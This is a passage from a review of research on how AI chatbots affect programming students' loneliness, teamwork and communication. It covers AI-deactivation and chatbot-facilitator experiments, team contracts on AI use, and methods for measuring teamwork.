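Zhang and colleagues plan to test whether some students do more than their share of their team's work. Logs of who added which lines will be less useful for this than they once were, since a student with a chatbot can now add a thousand lines without understanding any of them. A short individual interview about the team's code, like those Fowles and colleagues describe for weekly assignments, would be harder to pass without understanding the code.

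## Two weeks without AI assistants

So few students now do without chatbots that researchers who want a comparison group may have to pay users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 625 adults in the United States between May and July 2026. The participants were not students in particular, and many American students are on holiday for much of that period. But unlike the interviews, forum records and team projects, the study chose at random who would stop for two weeks. If people who like chatbots also tend to avoid company, random assignment should put about as many of them in each group.

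The participants also used AI much as students use it for coursework. For 84.7% of them, productivity was the most frequent use. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, reports that only 3.2% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection. A student who pastes an error message into a chatbot also wants a practical result, and if doing so reduces her contact with other people, that is unintended.

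Dora Zhao told Dolan that many earlier experiments had looked at what happens when people start using AI. Those experiments show the effects of the first few weeks, when a chatbot is still new. Taking it away from regular users tests the effects of an established habit, which most programming students now have.

### How the break worked

The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly in Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of those who joined, 306 had to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. The researchers balanced the two groups for how heavily people used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were.

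The control group also gave up AI assistants, but only for one day. According to Dolan, it took this break, which a control group normally wouldn't, to make the purpose of the study harder to guess and to keep dropout rates similar in the two groups. Both groups earned the same daily rate for abstaining, $80 for two weeks or $5.71 for one day, plus up to $22.25 for filling in the surveys.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. It could not detect other chatbots used on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report that use. Among those who stayed to the end, 81.4% of the two-week group and 91.6% of the one-day group kept to their break. The main estimates include people who used AI during their break, so a complete break might have had a slightly larger effect.

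Participants filled in long questionnaires before the break, halfway through it and at the end, with two shorter ones in between. On 11 days they also reported their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working. They filled in a last questionnaire two weeks after the break.

### Small changes in contact and loneliness

By the end, the two-week group was less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). A standard deviation describes how much people ordinarily differ, so on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference would be one point. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group ended up less lonely than about 54% of the control group, compared with 50% if the break had no effect.

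Participants interacted with more people in person, an increase of 0.18 SD. If the SD were five people a day, that would be about one more person a day. Social support, which covers the friends and relatives a person can turn to, rose by 0.10 SD. The paper's abstract also lists time spent socialising as a significant increase, but the average rise was not significant (p = 0.077). Working time, emotional state and general well-being did not clearly change.

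People who lost access to chatbots worked about as long as before and met more people. This suggests that chatbots do not free people to see their friends on a large scale. If they did, people who lost them should have worked longer and met fewer others. The result may not carry over to students, because a programming assignment has a deadline and a minimum standard. A student who needs four extra hours to finish one without a chatbot might have to take those hours from an evening with friends.

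All these effects are small, and the loneliness estimate is imprecise. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. Based on the published p-value, the true reduction in loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, and a change at the lower end would be too small to notice. The researchers had also preregistered a plan to compare only the first and last questionnaires, but they used all of them in the main analysis. This matters little because the planned comparison gave similar results.

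Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD (p = 0.02), which suggests that the benefit had not disappeared. The estimate is larger than the earlier one, but its plausible range, about 0.03 to 0.29 SD, overlaps heavily with the earlier range, so the benefit may not have grown.

The fall in loneliness may have lasted partly because people did not fully return to their earlier chatbot use. Among 172 people in the two-week group who shared their ChatGPT records, use was still lower in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it. The lasting fall could therefore come from the two weeks without AI, from lighter use afterwards, or from both. A student who went back to using a chatbot as much as before for the next assignment might lose the benefit sooner.

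### Whom people asked instead

When participants described how their social lives had changed, 41.5% reported better social interaction and 42.3% little or no change. Only 7.7% said they had asked people for things they would otherwise have asked AI for. If nearly all of the 263 people who finished the two-week break answered, that is about 20 people. Some of them had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues.

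The 7.7% is the most relevant figure for programming courses because it describes displacement directly: a person answered a question that would have gone to a chatbot. It is probably an underestimate, since participants mentioned this without being asked about it specifically, and few people remember whom they asked about minor things. But it is far below 41.5%, so much of the improvement may have had other causes. Some participants paid more attention to their social lives during the break. Filling in surveys about socialising may have encouraged this, although both groups filled them in.

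Zhao and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis, which suggested that socialising more and being more satisfied with it could explain some of the fall in loneliness. This is plausible, but the researchers did not assign anyone to socialise more, and people who already feel less lonely may go out more.

A smaller study gives more detail on why people might hesitate to ask others for help. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea, six of them university students, who went without chatbots for four working days. They wrote a diary entry when they felt the urge to use one, and were interviewed afterwards. Two of the ten, one of them a DJ, expected other people to find their questions tiring. An engineering undergraduate was afraid of being thought a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers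 others with questions that a quick search would answer. He asked people anyway, and found them more helpful than the chatbot. The study had no control group.

Others, such as a graduate student in computer science, put tasks off until the study was over, so some questions go unasked during a short break. An electrical engineering student thought that if the break had lasted a year, "discussions between people would be more active". He may be right, since few people can postpone their work that long.

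Students' fear of seeming a nuisance probably depends on whether their classmates are using chatbots. If only one student gives them up, her classmates may wonder why she is asking them, and may paste her question into ChatGPT. If the whole class stops, asking a classmate about a loop becomes ordinary again. Zhao and colleagues' experiment could not detect this change because it assigned individuals, most of whose friends and coworkers presumably kept using AI. An experiment that assigned whole course sections could detect it.

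A break may also make it easier than usual to ask other people for help. Someone who is being paid to avoid ChatGPT has a good excuse to ask a colleague how to word an email, and the break gives them something to talk about. Students don't have this excuse in an ordinary week.

### Who knew, and who left

Participants knew whether their break lasted one day or fourteen, and someone who has just gone two weeks without AI may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. The control group's one-day break makes the study's purpose only a little harder to guess. However, if participants had just been giving pleasing answers, they would probably have reported better moods and greater well-being too, but they did not clearly do so. To produce this pattern by trying to please, they would have needed a fairly specific idea of what the researchers hoped to find.

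Dropout was higher in the control group, despite an attempt to keep it equal. At the end of the break, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) in the two-week group completed the questionnaire, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the control group. At the follow-up, 233 of 306 (76.1%) and 209 of 319 (65.5%) did so. More of the two-week group may have stayed, despite their harder task, because they had $80 at stake.

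This could exaggerate the effect. A busy person with plenty of friends may not bother with another survey once her $5.71 is safe, while a lonelier person has time for it. The control group would then look lonelier than it really was. To see how much this could matter, suppose that the people missing from the two-week group at follow-up were typical of that group. For dropout to explain the whole difference, the missing 34.5% of the control group would have to be less lonely than the rest of it by:

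0.16 ÷ 0.345 ≈ 0.46 SD

That would be a large gap, so dropout probably does not explain the whole effect, but a gap half that size would halve it. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for missing answers if the information people had already given can predict them. It cannot correct for unreported changes, such as a friendship that began in week three and left someone too busy to reply.

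The sample also leaves out people who would refuse to give up AI for $40 a week, and they may include the most dependent users. One undergraduate in the study by Oh and colleagues said she would not have taken part during a week with a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Students like her may be the ones to worry about most in a programming course, and an experiment that relies on volunteers would tend to miss them.

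OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded part of the participants' pay but had no role in the study's design or analysis. The findings are not favorable to its product, so there is little reason to suspect that the funding influenced them.

### Contact is not skill

Even if its estimates are right, the experiment can't show whether the break changed participants' communication skills, because it measured only their contact with others and their feelings. Nobody observed them explaining anything, settling a disagreement or working with a stranger before or after the break. Mara, the hypothetical student who asked her classmates less but explained code as well as ever, would probably ask them more again if she lost her chatbot, with no change in her skill.

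Two weeks is also a short time to gain or lose such a skill. A person who asks her brother for a recipe gets some practice in asking, but very little in describing a technical problem to someone who cannot see it. Finding no change in skill after two weeks would not have been very reassuring about four years of heavy chatbot use.

Giving up a chatbot may not undo the effects of having relied on one. Most adults in the study could presumably turn to people they knew before they started using a chatbot. A student who has used one since school may arrive at university, ask it everything in the first term, and know hardly anyone on her course by the second. If the chatbot is then taken away, she has nobody to ask when her program breaks. The break might make her lonelier, at least at first. Or it might push her to talk to a classmate, which could help her more than it would help someone who already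 has friends on the course.

### Years of use and time per day

The break reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer. Daily time spent on it made no clear difference. This complicates the claim that heavy use causes the harm, because "heavy" usually means frequent. On this evidence, a final-year student who has asked a chatbot three questions a day since school could benefit more from a break than a first-year student who started last month and uses one all evening.

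One explanation is that people slowly lose the habit of asking each other, so long-standing users have more of it to recover. But people were not randomly assigned to open accounts early, so early users may also differ in age, job or living arrangements. Any of these could affect how much they benefit from two weeks without AI.

The lack of a clear difference by daily time is weak evidence that spending more time on ChatGPT each day is harmless. Everyone in the study used it for at least 15 minutes a day, so there were no light users to compare with. Differences between subgroups are also much harder to detect than an average effect. If the break reduced loneliness by 0.20 SD among the heavier half of users and not at all among the lighter half, a study this precise would still miss that difference roughly four times in ten.

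In an earlier experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some received impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day did end up lonelier and socialised less, even after accounting for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. The link with socialising was weaker for impersonal topics than for conversations on any topic participants liked.

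Fang and colleagues assigned the topics and the type of chatbot at random, but participants chose how long to talk. Some may have talked for longer because they were already lonely, for example because their friends were away that month. The study also had no group without a chatbot. It found that heavier users became lonelier, while the other study found that heavier users did not clearly gain more from stopping. Both findings would be true if loneliness increased chatbot use more than chatbot use increased loneliness.

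Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, followed its own users for longer. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) found that, among about 2,000 people, well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. A Chinese article on the research, *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), adds that only 624 (28%) of the 2,192 people surveyed in March answered again six months later. Their ratings of their relationships had not changed significantly, although 7% described turning to AI instead of asking for help. Nobody knows how relationships changed for the people who did not answer again.

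The same people felt slightly less competent after six months (4.12, down from 4.21), and the fall was three times as large among those aged 18 to 24. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found at their follow-up that people who had taken the long break felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group. Both results concern confidence, though, so they don't show whether a break would make students better at explaining a program.

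### Experiments that add a chatbot

Few experiments have randomly varied students' chatbot use and also recorded their contact with other people. The closest one in programming dates from 2023, when Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024, *The GPT Surprise*) offered GPT-4 to 3,581 randomly chosen students in a free online course and withheld the offer from 2,250 others. Two weeks later, attendance at the course's weekly sections was about three percentage points lower among students offered GPT-4. The difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

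This probably happened because some students lost interest in the course as a whole, not because the chatbot replaced people. Only 14.2% of the students offered the chatbot used it before the midterm exam, and those who did had been attending slightly more sections than the rest. The offer also reduced homework completion by 4.6 points and exam participation by 4.3. Students do homework alone, so avoiding each other cannot explain the drop in homework. Nie and colleagues suggest that reading about GPT-4 may have made students worry that programming jobs would disappear. If so, the announcement affected students more than the chatbot itself did.

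Other experiments have studied chatbots as company. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment with 296 new university students in which only those who texted a human peer became less lonely. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that personal conversations with chatbots left French adults lonelier.

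A chatbot can also increase how much students talk to people. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied 759 business students who had to discuss a company's problems in class. Each student prepared for two of ten classes, chosen at random, by arguing aloud with a voice chatbot that took the opposite side. Teaching assistants who did not know which students had been assigned the chatbot counted how often each student chose to speak.

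Practising made no difference in the class it was meant for. Students spoke less in the next class after a first conversation of at least ten minutes. After a second conversation of that length, they made about 31% more contributions per class for the rest of the course, or roughly one more every four or five classes. The increase was about half as large when the researchers counted everyone assigned a second session, including those who skipped it or kept it short. Every student was assigned two sessions, so the researchers compared students who had already had their sessions with those still waiting.

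Chatbot use could increase or reduce students' contact with classmates, depending on what they use it for. These students used it to rehearse a conversation, but a student who pastes in an error message is using it to avoid having to ask someone. The teaching assistants' counts are better evidence than a questionnaire because they record what students did in front of other people. But a student who speaks more often may only be repeating herself, and the teaching assistants did not judge whether anyone had learned to listen to an objection.

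## Courses that build chatbots into group work

Salomon, Chin and colleagues (2025) found in *An Exploration of How Generative AI Affects Workflow and Collaboration* that when students may use chatbots however they like, some turn to AI before their teammates and talk less to each other. A teacher can instead give the chatbot a fixed job, such as playing a client whom the group has to interview or drawing a silent member into a discussion. The business students who rehearsed arguments aloud with a chatbot later spoke more in class, which suggests that the effect of chatbots on communication may depend a good deal on how they are used.

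### Interviewing a company that does not exist

At the Technical University of Denmark, master's students learning about quality control in drug and food production have to audit a fictional pharmaceutical company. Each group prepares questions, interviews the company's representative, asks for documents and writes a report on the rules the company has broken. Teachers used to play the representative, but with three teachers and up to 120 students, this took so much time that it limited enrolment. In *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning*, Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues (2026) describe using a chatbot to play the representative for some groups. The chatbot searched earlier audits for the question most like the one a student had typed, and based its reply on the answer a teacher had given.

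Groups could choose whom to interview. In spring 2024, three of the 21 groups (18 of 119 students) chose the chatbot, and in spring 2025, nine of 23 did (43 of 113). That autumn, six students from a more practical programme interviewed both, with 45 minutes for each. Students gave these average ratings out of five:

| | Teacher, spring 2025 (13 students) | Chatbot, spring 2025 (18 students) | Teacher, autumn 2025 (6 students) | Chatbot, autumn 2025 (same 6) |
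|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy with the experience | 4.69 | 4.17 | 4.50 | 3.17 |
| Quality of the answers | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.33 | 2.33 |
| Would recommend it | 4.92 | 4.22 | 4.50 | 2.50 |

Students found the chatbot easier in some ways because it gave them a transcript and the group could stop between questions to discuss an answer without keeping anyone waiting. Six of those who chose it in 2025 expected it to be less stressful than a teacher, and one wanted to avoid the awkwardness of interrupting a teacher mid-answer.

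The chatbot was worse at conversation than the teachers were. It forgot what the group had already asked, needed simply worded questions and did not recognise that "document" and "procedure" can mean much the same. With a teacher, students could read body language, disagree and change the direction of the conversation. But teachers talked for so long that groups ran out of time, and some students felt it would be rude to interrupt.

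Auditors have to cut people off politely as part of their job, so the chatbot may have removed some useful practice along with the awkwardness. It ran on a very small language model, which the researchers chose because it rarely strayed from the stored answers. A current model would follow the conversation much better, and a teacher could instruct it to ramble or dodge questions. Students would then learn to notice evasive answers, though they still wouldn't have to worry about offending anyone.

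The autumn students, who worked part-time in companies and had carried out real audits, rated the chatbot much lower than the beginners did. The beginners may have rated it higher partly because they did not know what an audit is like. The autumn students found neither interview very stressful (2.00 out of five with the teacher and 1.83 with the chatbot, not a significant difference).

Nobody tested whether either kind of practice made students better interviewers. Teachers marked the report but not the interview, so students could get a good grade without interviewing well. Students who had used the chatbot got slightly lower final grades than the class as a whole (8.7 against 9.1 in 2025, on a scale that goes up to 12), but they had chosen to use it. A better test would have been an interview with an unfamiliar person at the end of the course, without AI.

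If an ordinary audit also takes 45 minutes, 23 groups need about 17 hours of a teacher's time. The chatbot could save most of that time, although someone has to collect and check the stored answers, and at least one group still had a teaching assistant in the room. The main risk is that students use the chatbot like a search engine instead of interviewing it. One autumn student said that with the chatbot they "just fire off all our questions quickly" without reading the replies or following them up.

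A close equivalent in programming is the requirements interview, in which a team finds out what a client wants a program to do. An experience report by Alves and Cipriano in the *Proceedings of the 31st ACM Conference on Innovation and Technology* (2026) covers using a chatbot to train computing students for these interviews. The Danish audits are a reason to keep at least one interview with a person.

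### Agreeing on the rules first

Students usually use chatbots in team projects whether or not the teacher has planned for it. In *Enabling Student Ownership of LLM-Use through Team Contracts*, a two-page teaching tip in the same *Proceedings*, Westerman and Carruthers (2026) recommend that teams write a contract about chatbot use. According to Nizamani and colleagues, Westerman and Carruthers observed that teammates held very different attitudes to chatbots, which caused hidden tension unless the team negotiated openly. For example, one student may think that generating code is cheating while another generates her whole share of the project, and neither may learn of the difference until there is a problem.

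Team contracts predate chatbots but could be extended to cover them. At FAU, a German university, teams in project courses write down their goals, norms, rewards and sanctions, hand in a signed copy after the first week, and must sign any later changes. A team could add which tasks members may give to a chatbot, whether they must tell the others, who tests the resulting code, and what happens if the member who produced it can't explain it. *How Do Software Engineering Students Use Generative AI in Real-World Capstone Projects?* suggests an AI coordinator to oversee the choice of models and the checking of their output, and a large team could also name one.

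Such a contract might have helped the student who spent hours repairing code without knowing that AI had written it. In the journal version of the study that quoted him, Kharrufa, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) argue that tools should make AI use more transparent to teammates. A contract requires the same openness without new software, but it depends on students being honest.

It is unclear how much a contract changes. The tension that Westerman and Carruthers observed is a reason to try one, but only a comparison with teams that had no contract could show whether it helps. Some related evidence comes from *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026), a study of contracts that undergraduates learning to program wrote for themselves. Many of the students could not keep to their own rules, because doing so took self-control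 in hundreds of small decisions.

Teammates might remind each other of the rules, while a student working alone has no one to do so. But the University of Twente's *Team Contracts* warns that many teams never refer back to their contract, and says the main benefit is clarifying expectations at the start. If that is right, the contract helps communication most through the conversation in the first week, when students have to say what they want and settle a disagreement with people they may hardly know.

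A team could avoid discussing how it will work together by asking a chatbot to write its charter, which would probably read better than one the team wrote itself. A Duke University project running from autumn 2026 to spring 2027 will test a chatbot that helps teams write their charters. Whether students still debate the terms will matter more than the quality of the charters.

The contracts take a modest amount of the teacher's time. Thirty teams might need half an hour of class time, and reading their contracts for ten minutes each would take another five hours. Reminders add to this. In *GenAI Contract*, a guide for teachers, Padiyath and colleagues advise timing reflections on the personal version to coincide with exams and major projects, and putting a short reminder at the top of homework. They also advise making the contract count enough toward the grade to encourage participation without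 putting undue pressure on students. Penalties could backfire by giving students another reason to hide their chatbot use from classmates, as many already do.

### Parts a chatbot could play

In a position paper, Kiesler and colleagues consider what roles AI might play as a member of a student group. The paper is a thought experiment, and they stress that they are not recommending every role. In introductory courses, AI could get silent groups talking, as a teacher does when walking round the room. It could also pose as a student whose questions the real students answer, or act as a partner in pair programming. In project courses, it could manage the project, mediate conflicts, or fill in for a teammate who drops out or does too little.

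These roles would give students different kinds of practice. A pretend student makes them explain things and takes nothing away from their classmates unless it replaces one. A mediator might show two angry teammates how to settle an argument, or teach them to always expect someone else to settle it. A substitute teammate keeps the project going but makes it easier to give up on the real teammate, as in the team that decided it didn't "really need" its missing member. Kiesler and colleagues note that a substitution would affect the replaced student and probably the whole class.

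They also warn that replacing every peer in a group could harm the student community, and suggest keeping several people in each group where possible. An AI mediator lacks some information about the group. It may have a record of the deadline but not of what one teammate said to another in the corridor.

These roles appeal largely because they could save staff time, since teachers and teaching assistants now do most of the facilitating and mediating. They would save less time if a teacher had to read the logs and step in whenever a mediation went badly. One proposal aims instead to improve human contact by having AI observe office hours and give the teaching assistant feedback on how they dealt with the student.

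### A chatbot that runs the discussion

Researchers have tested the facilitator in controlled experiments. For *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) recruited 414 adults online, not programming students in particular, and put them into 138 groups of three. Each group used a text chat to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others could not. In this "hidden profile" task, a group could identify the best candidate only by combining its members' private facts. Three programmers who each know a different part of a bug are in a similar position.

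The researchers randomly assigned 46 groups to have no facilitator, 46 to have a chatbot that messaged the whole group, and 46 to have one that messaged each member privately. After each message in the discussion, a language model rated from 0 to 100 how much the group would benefit from a summary, from a nudge to a quiet member, and from an argument for a different candidate. The chatbot sent the highest-rated type of message if its rating was above 70. It did not have the facts about the candidates, so it could not give away the answer.

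With no facilitator, 15 of the 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With each kind of chatbot, 26 did (56.5%). This is a large improvement, but the odds of success with each chatbot could plausibly have risen by anywhere from 15% to more than sixfold.

Whether the groups communicated better is less clear. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a chatbot had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, so they may have succeeded partly because they were more willing to agree. Groups with the shared chatbot revealed an average of only 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without a chatbot. Groups with private chatbots revealed 1.9, which was not significantly different from groups without a chatbot, yet they chose correctly as often as groups with the shared chatbot.

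The nudges did not make members contribute more equal amounts of text, and groups sent a similar number of messages with or without them. The researchers had excluded 42 groups because at least one member never cast a final vote, and a few others because they said too little. A teacher would probably worry most about groups like these, but the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot would help them.

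*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence about quiet members. In this experiment, AI facilitators led the member who shared least to bring up more separate facts, even though groups sent no more messages overall. The AI facilitators addressed a particular person in 68% of their messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, and 23% of the human facilitators never addressed anyone individually. The human facilitators were participants given the job, so a trained teacher might do better. Córdova and colleagues point out that the additional facts did not reliably lead to better decisions.

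An AI facilitator does not necessarily make people feel more included. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), participants' average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of two AI versions. Participants in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) liked having an AI facilitator manage speaking turns and time, but this does not show that their discussions improved.

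Running such a facilitator in a classroom takes more work than in a text chat. Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, gave 11 groups of schoolteachers a voice chatbot that joined their discussions as a peer. The part of the program that decided when the chatbot should speak took several months to refine. Three researchers looked after the groups, and the sound still failed in two of them. Groups also tended to treat the chatbot as a tool when it had a British accent and as a colleague when it had an Indian or African American one, although its instructions were identical. With so few groups, this could be chance, but a teacher could easily change how students treat a chatbot without meaning to. A shared text chat needs no microphones, but students then practise typing to each other instead of talking.

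If a chatbot is good at drawing people out, there is also a risk that they will prefer talking to it over their teammates. One participant in the hiring experiment wrote that the chatbot "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did".

All the gains in these experiments were measured while the chatbot facilitator was present, so the experiments do not show whether any improvement would last after its removal. Córdova and colleagues held only one session per group, and warn that groups could get used to the help and become worse at organising themselves. Students who repeatedly hear the chatbot ask "what do you think?" at the right moment might instead start asking it themselves.

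## How communication and teamwork can be measured

Whether students pick up such habits from a chatbot is a question about skill. Research on chatbots in computing education has rarely looked at social effects of any kind. For *Beyond the Benefits*, Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025) screened 1,677 papers from 2022 to July 2025 and kept 224 that discussed harms of generative AI in university computing courses. Only 19 of these (8.5%) mentioned social harms, fewer than mentioned any other kind of harm.

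Bernstein and colleagues did not count how many of the 19 papers relied on self-report, in which people describe their own behaviour, feelings or skill. They graded papers by strength of evidence, but their top grade, "measured evidence", covers surveys and interviews as well as controlled experiments, so a paper could earn it even if no one had observed students talking to each other. The social harms they describe were all reported by students, such as feeling pressure to use ChatGPT to keep up with classmates, or finding that code from teammates' chatbots did not fit together. The review also covered only harms, so it would have excluded a paper that found only that chatbots got students talking.

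In a second review, *The Impacts of Students’ GenAI Interactions on Their Social and Psychological Dynamics*, Lee and Rowley (2026) look at these effects in engineering and computing education. They were still screening papers, so they don't give a count of self-report studies either, but they had found fewer than ten engineering papers that touched on social or psychological effects even indirectly. For computing, they quote the same 19 papers and 8.5% as the first review, so the two reviews are not independent evidence of how small this literature is.

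### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure teamwork. *Challenges in Understanding the Relationship between Teamwork Quality and Project Success* (2024) describes a scale that Hoegl and Gemuenden published in 2001. The scale covers communication, coordination, balance of contributions, mutual support, effort and cohesion. *The Influence of Teamwork Quality on Software Team Performance* (2017) reports a test of an adapted version on 199 members of 29 Dutch software teams, who rated statements about their team from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

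The adapted scales had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79 to 0.92. Alpha is usually between 0 and 1, and is high when people who agree with one statement on a scale also tend to agree with the others. A high alpha does not show that their answers are true. For example, five positive statements about a team will have a high alpha if people who like their team agree with all five and people who don't like their team disagree with them.

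Team members who rated their teamwork highly also tended to rate their team's performance highly. Teamwork ratings explained 66% of the variation in members' own ratings of performance, but only 40% of the variation in ratings by stakeholders outside the team. *Teamwork Quality and Project Success in Software Development*, a survey by Lindsjørn and colleagues of 477 people in 71 teams, found a wider gap. Teamwork quality had a positive effect on performance as rated by members and team leaders, but a negligible effect as rated by product owners, who decide what the team should build. In the 2024 study, answers from 196 people in 34 teams on large projects did not fit the established model, so researchers should check the scale again before using it on student teams with chatbots.

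One of the communication questions in the Dutch study is about how often team members communicate. If chatbots answer a team's routine questions, its members may talk less often and score lower on communication, even if they explain things to each other just as well as before.

The Team-Q, which Britton and colleagues developed for undergraduates, covers what each student does in the team, including encouraging others to contribute and handling conflict. According to *Assessing Teamwork in Undergraduate Education*, it had high internal consistency and satisfactory agreement between raters, although outside raters were hard to arrange. *Generative AI and Extended Reality in Collaborative Architectural Design Education* (2026) describes giving it to architecture students before and after they used generative AI. Such a study needs a comparison group, because Britton and colleagues found signs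 that teamwork improves even without AI when teachers teach and assess it.

Other questionnaires measure students' sense of belonging, which is a feeling rather than a skill. Fong, Watkins and Herman (2026), in *Developing a Survey Instrument for Sense of Belonging in Computing Courses*, tested 12 questions on 514 students. The survey covers students' motivations, opportunities, competencies and perceptions, with three questions on each, to help explain why someone does or doesn't feel they belong. Alpha was above 0.70 for each group of three and above 0.90 overall. An older survey, such as the one in *Measuring Students' Sense of Belonging in Introductory CS Courses* (Moudgalya, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021), may be more useful for comparisons with the years before chatbots.

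*Do medical students and young physicians assess reliably their self-efficacy* (Gude, Finset and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether people can rate their own communication skills. Researchers filmed 62 Norwegian medical students talking to an actor who played a patient, once just before graduation and again about two years later. Before each consultation, the students rated their confidence in 18 communication tasks. Trained observers then scored the films.

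At graduation, confidence and observed skill were almost unrelated (r = −0.08). Two years later, the more skilled doctors tended to be less confident (r = −0.34). Observed skill had risen by about two thirds of a standard deviation, while average confidence had hardly changed. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have missed the improvement, even though the questionnaire was internally consistent (α = 0.85).

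Self-ratings can still be useful. The doctors rated their general confidence, and people may be better at judging a particular conversation after they have had it. Gude and colleagues cite four earlier studies using video in which self-reported skills correlated with experts' scores at 0.31 to 0.64. Even at 0.64, self-ratings would account for only about 40% of the variation in those scores.

### Ratings by teammates

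Teammates see things a teacher misses, such as who answers messages and who turns up. CATME, an online system in which students rate themselves and their teammates, covers five areas: how much someone contributes, how they interact with teammates, whether they help keep the team on track, whether they expect good work, and whether they have the knowledge and skills the project needs. Students give each person a score from 1 to 5 in each area, using descriptions of typical behaviour at 1, 3 and 5. Each student in a team of four makes 20 ratings, compared with 132 in an earlier version.

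Ohland, Loughry and colleagues (2012), in *The Comprehensive Assessment of Team Member Effectiveness*, reported reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 for the five areas. These figures match what their results imply for an average of eight ratings per student, but nobody in the study received more than four. Reliability depends on the number of raters:

reliability = P ÷ (P + M/n)

Here P is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people rated, M is the share that comes from raters disagreeing about particular people (including random error), and n is the number of raters. For interacting with teammates, P was 29.3% and M was 35.7%:

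With eight raters: 29.3 ÷ (29.3 + 35.7/8) ≈ 0.87

With three raters: 29.3 ÷ (29.3 + 35.7/3) ≈ 0.71

The first result is the published one. The second is more realistic for a team of four, where each student has three teammates as raters. The reliabilities for the five areas then range from 0.46 to 0.77, which is high enough to notice a team in trouble but rather low for comparing individual students.

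The remaining 35% of the variation came from some raters being stricter than others, which the formula leaves out. If one member of a team of four marks everyone a point too low, each teammate's average falls by a third of a point, while the strict rater's own average stays the same. Ohland and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be real, since a student may treat one teammate better than another.

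Students also rate generously. A 3 is supposed to mean satisfactory, but the average rating was about 4.2, which leaves little room to show improvement. Practice may help, since *Team Tenure* reports that civil engineering students rated their teammates more consistently when their teams had more experience with CATME. But if students rate differently as they gain experience, that may explain part of any change in scores between the first and final year.

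For research on chatbots, the most worrying problem is the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect raises their ratings in others. In a sample of 358 students, ratings for contributing to the team's work and for interacting with teammates correlated at 0.71. Students who contribute more may really interact better, but if a student uses a chatbot to hand in a lot of working code, grateful teammates may also rate her highly for listening. Contribution also predicted whether teammates wanted to work with someone again better than interaction or any other factor did.

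### Records of messages and code

Forum and chat logs avoid errors caused by faulty memory and generous ratings. A researcher can count posts or sort them by type, for example into requests for explanations and requests for finished answers. The count is exact, but sorting requires judgement. A change of platform can also alter what gets counted, as may have happened in the North Carolina forum data.

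In some courses, researchers can also study students' messages to chatbots. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) analyses 19,418 turns of conversation between an AI and 110 undergraduates who were programming. Top performers tended to ask questions and explore, while low performers more often delegated tasks and asked for ready-made solutions. Such logs can show what kind of help students seek, but not whether they would otherwise have asked a person.

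Many researchers measure teamwork on projects using records from version control software such as Git, which stores each saved set of changes (a commit) with its author and date. In *Student Teamwork on Programming Projects*, Gitinabard, Okoilu and colleagues (2020) examined these records for pairs in a Java course. Two experienced teaching assistants sorted 100 projects into three types. In collaborative pairs, each student did 30% to 70% of the work on at least two of the same parts of the project. In cooperative pairs, the students divided the parts between them. In solo-submit pairs, one student did most of the work.

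These labels describe who did the work, not how well the two students got on. A pair that programs together on one laptop may save everything under one name, which makes it look as if one student worked alone. Gitinabard and colleagues knew of this problem, and in 2016 the course asked students to mention pair programming in their commit messages, but only 247 of about 17,900 commits mentioned it.

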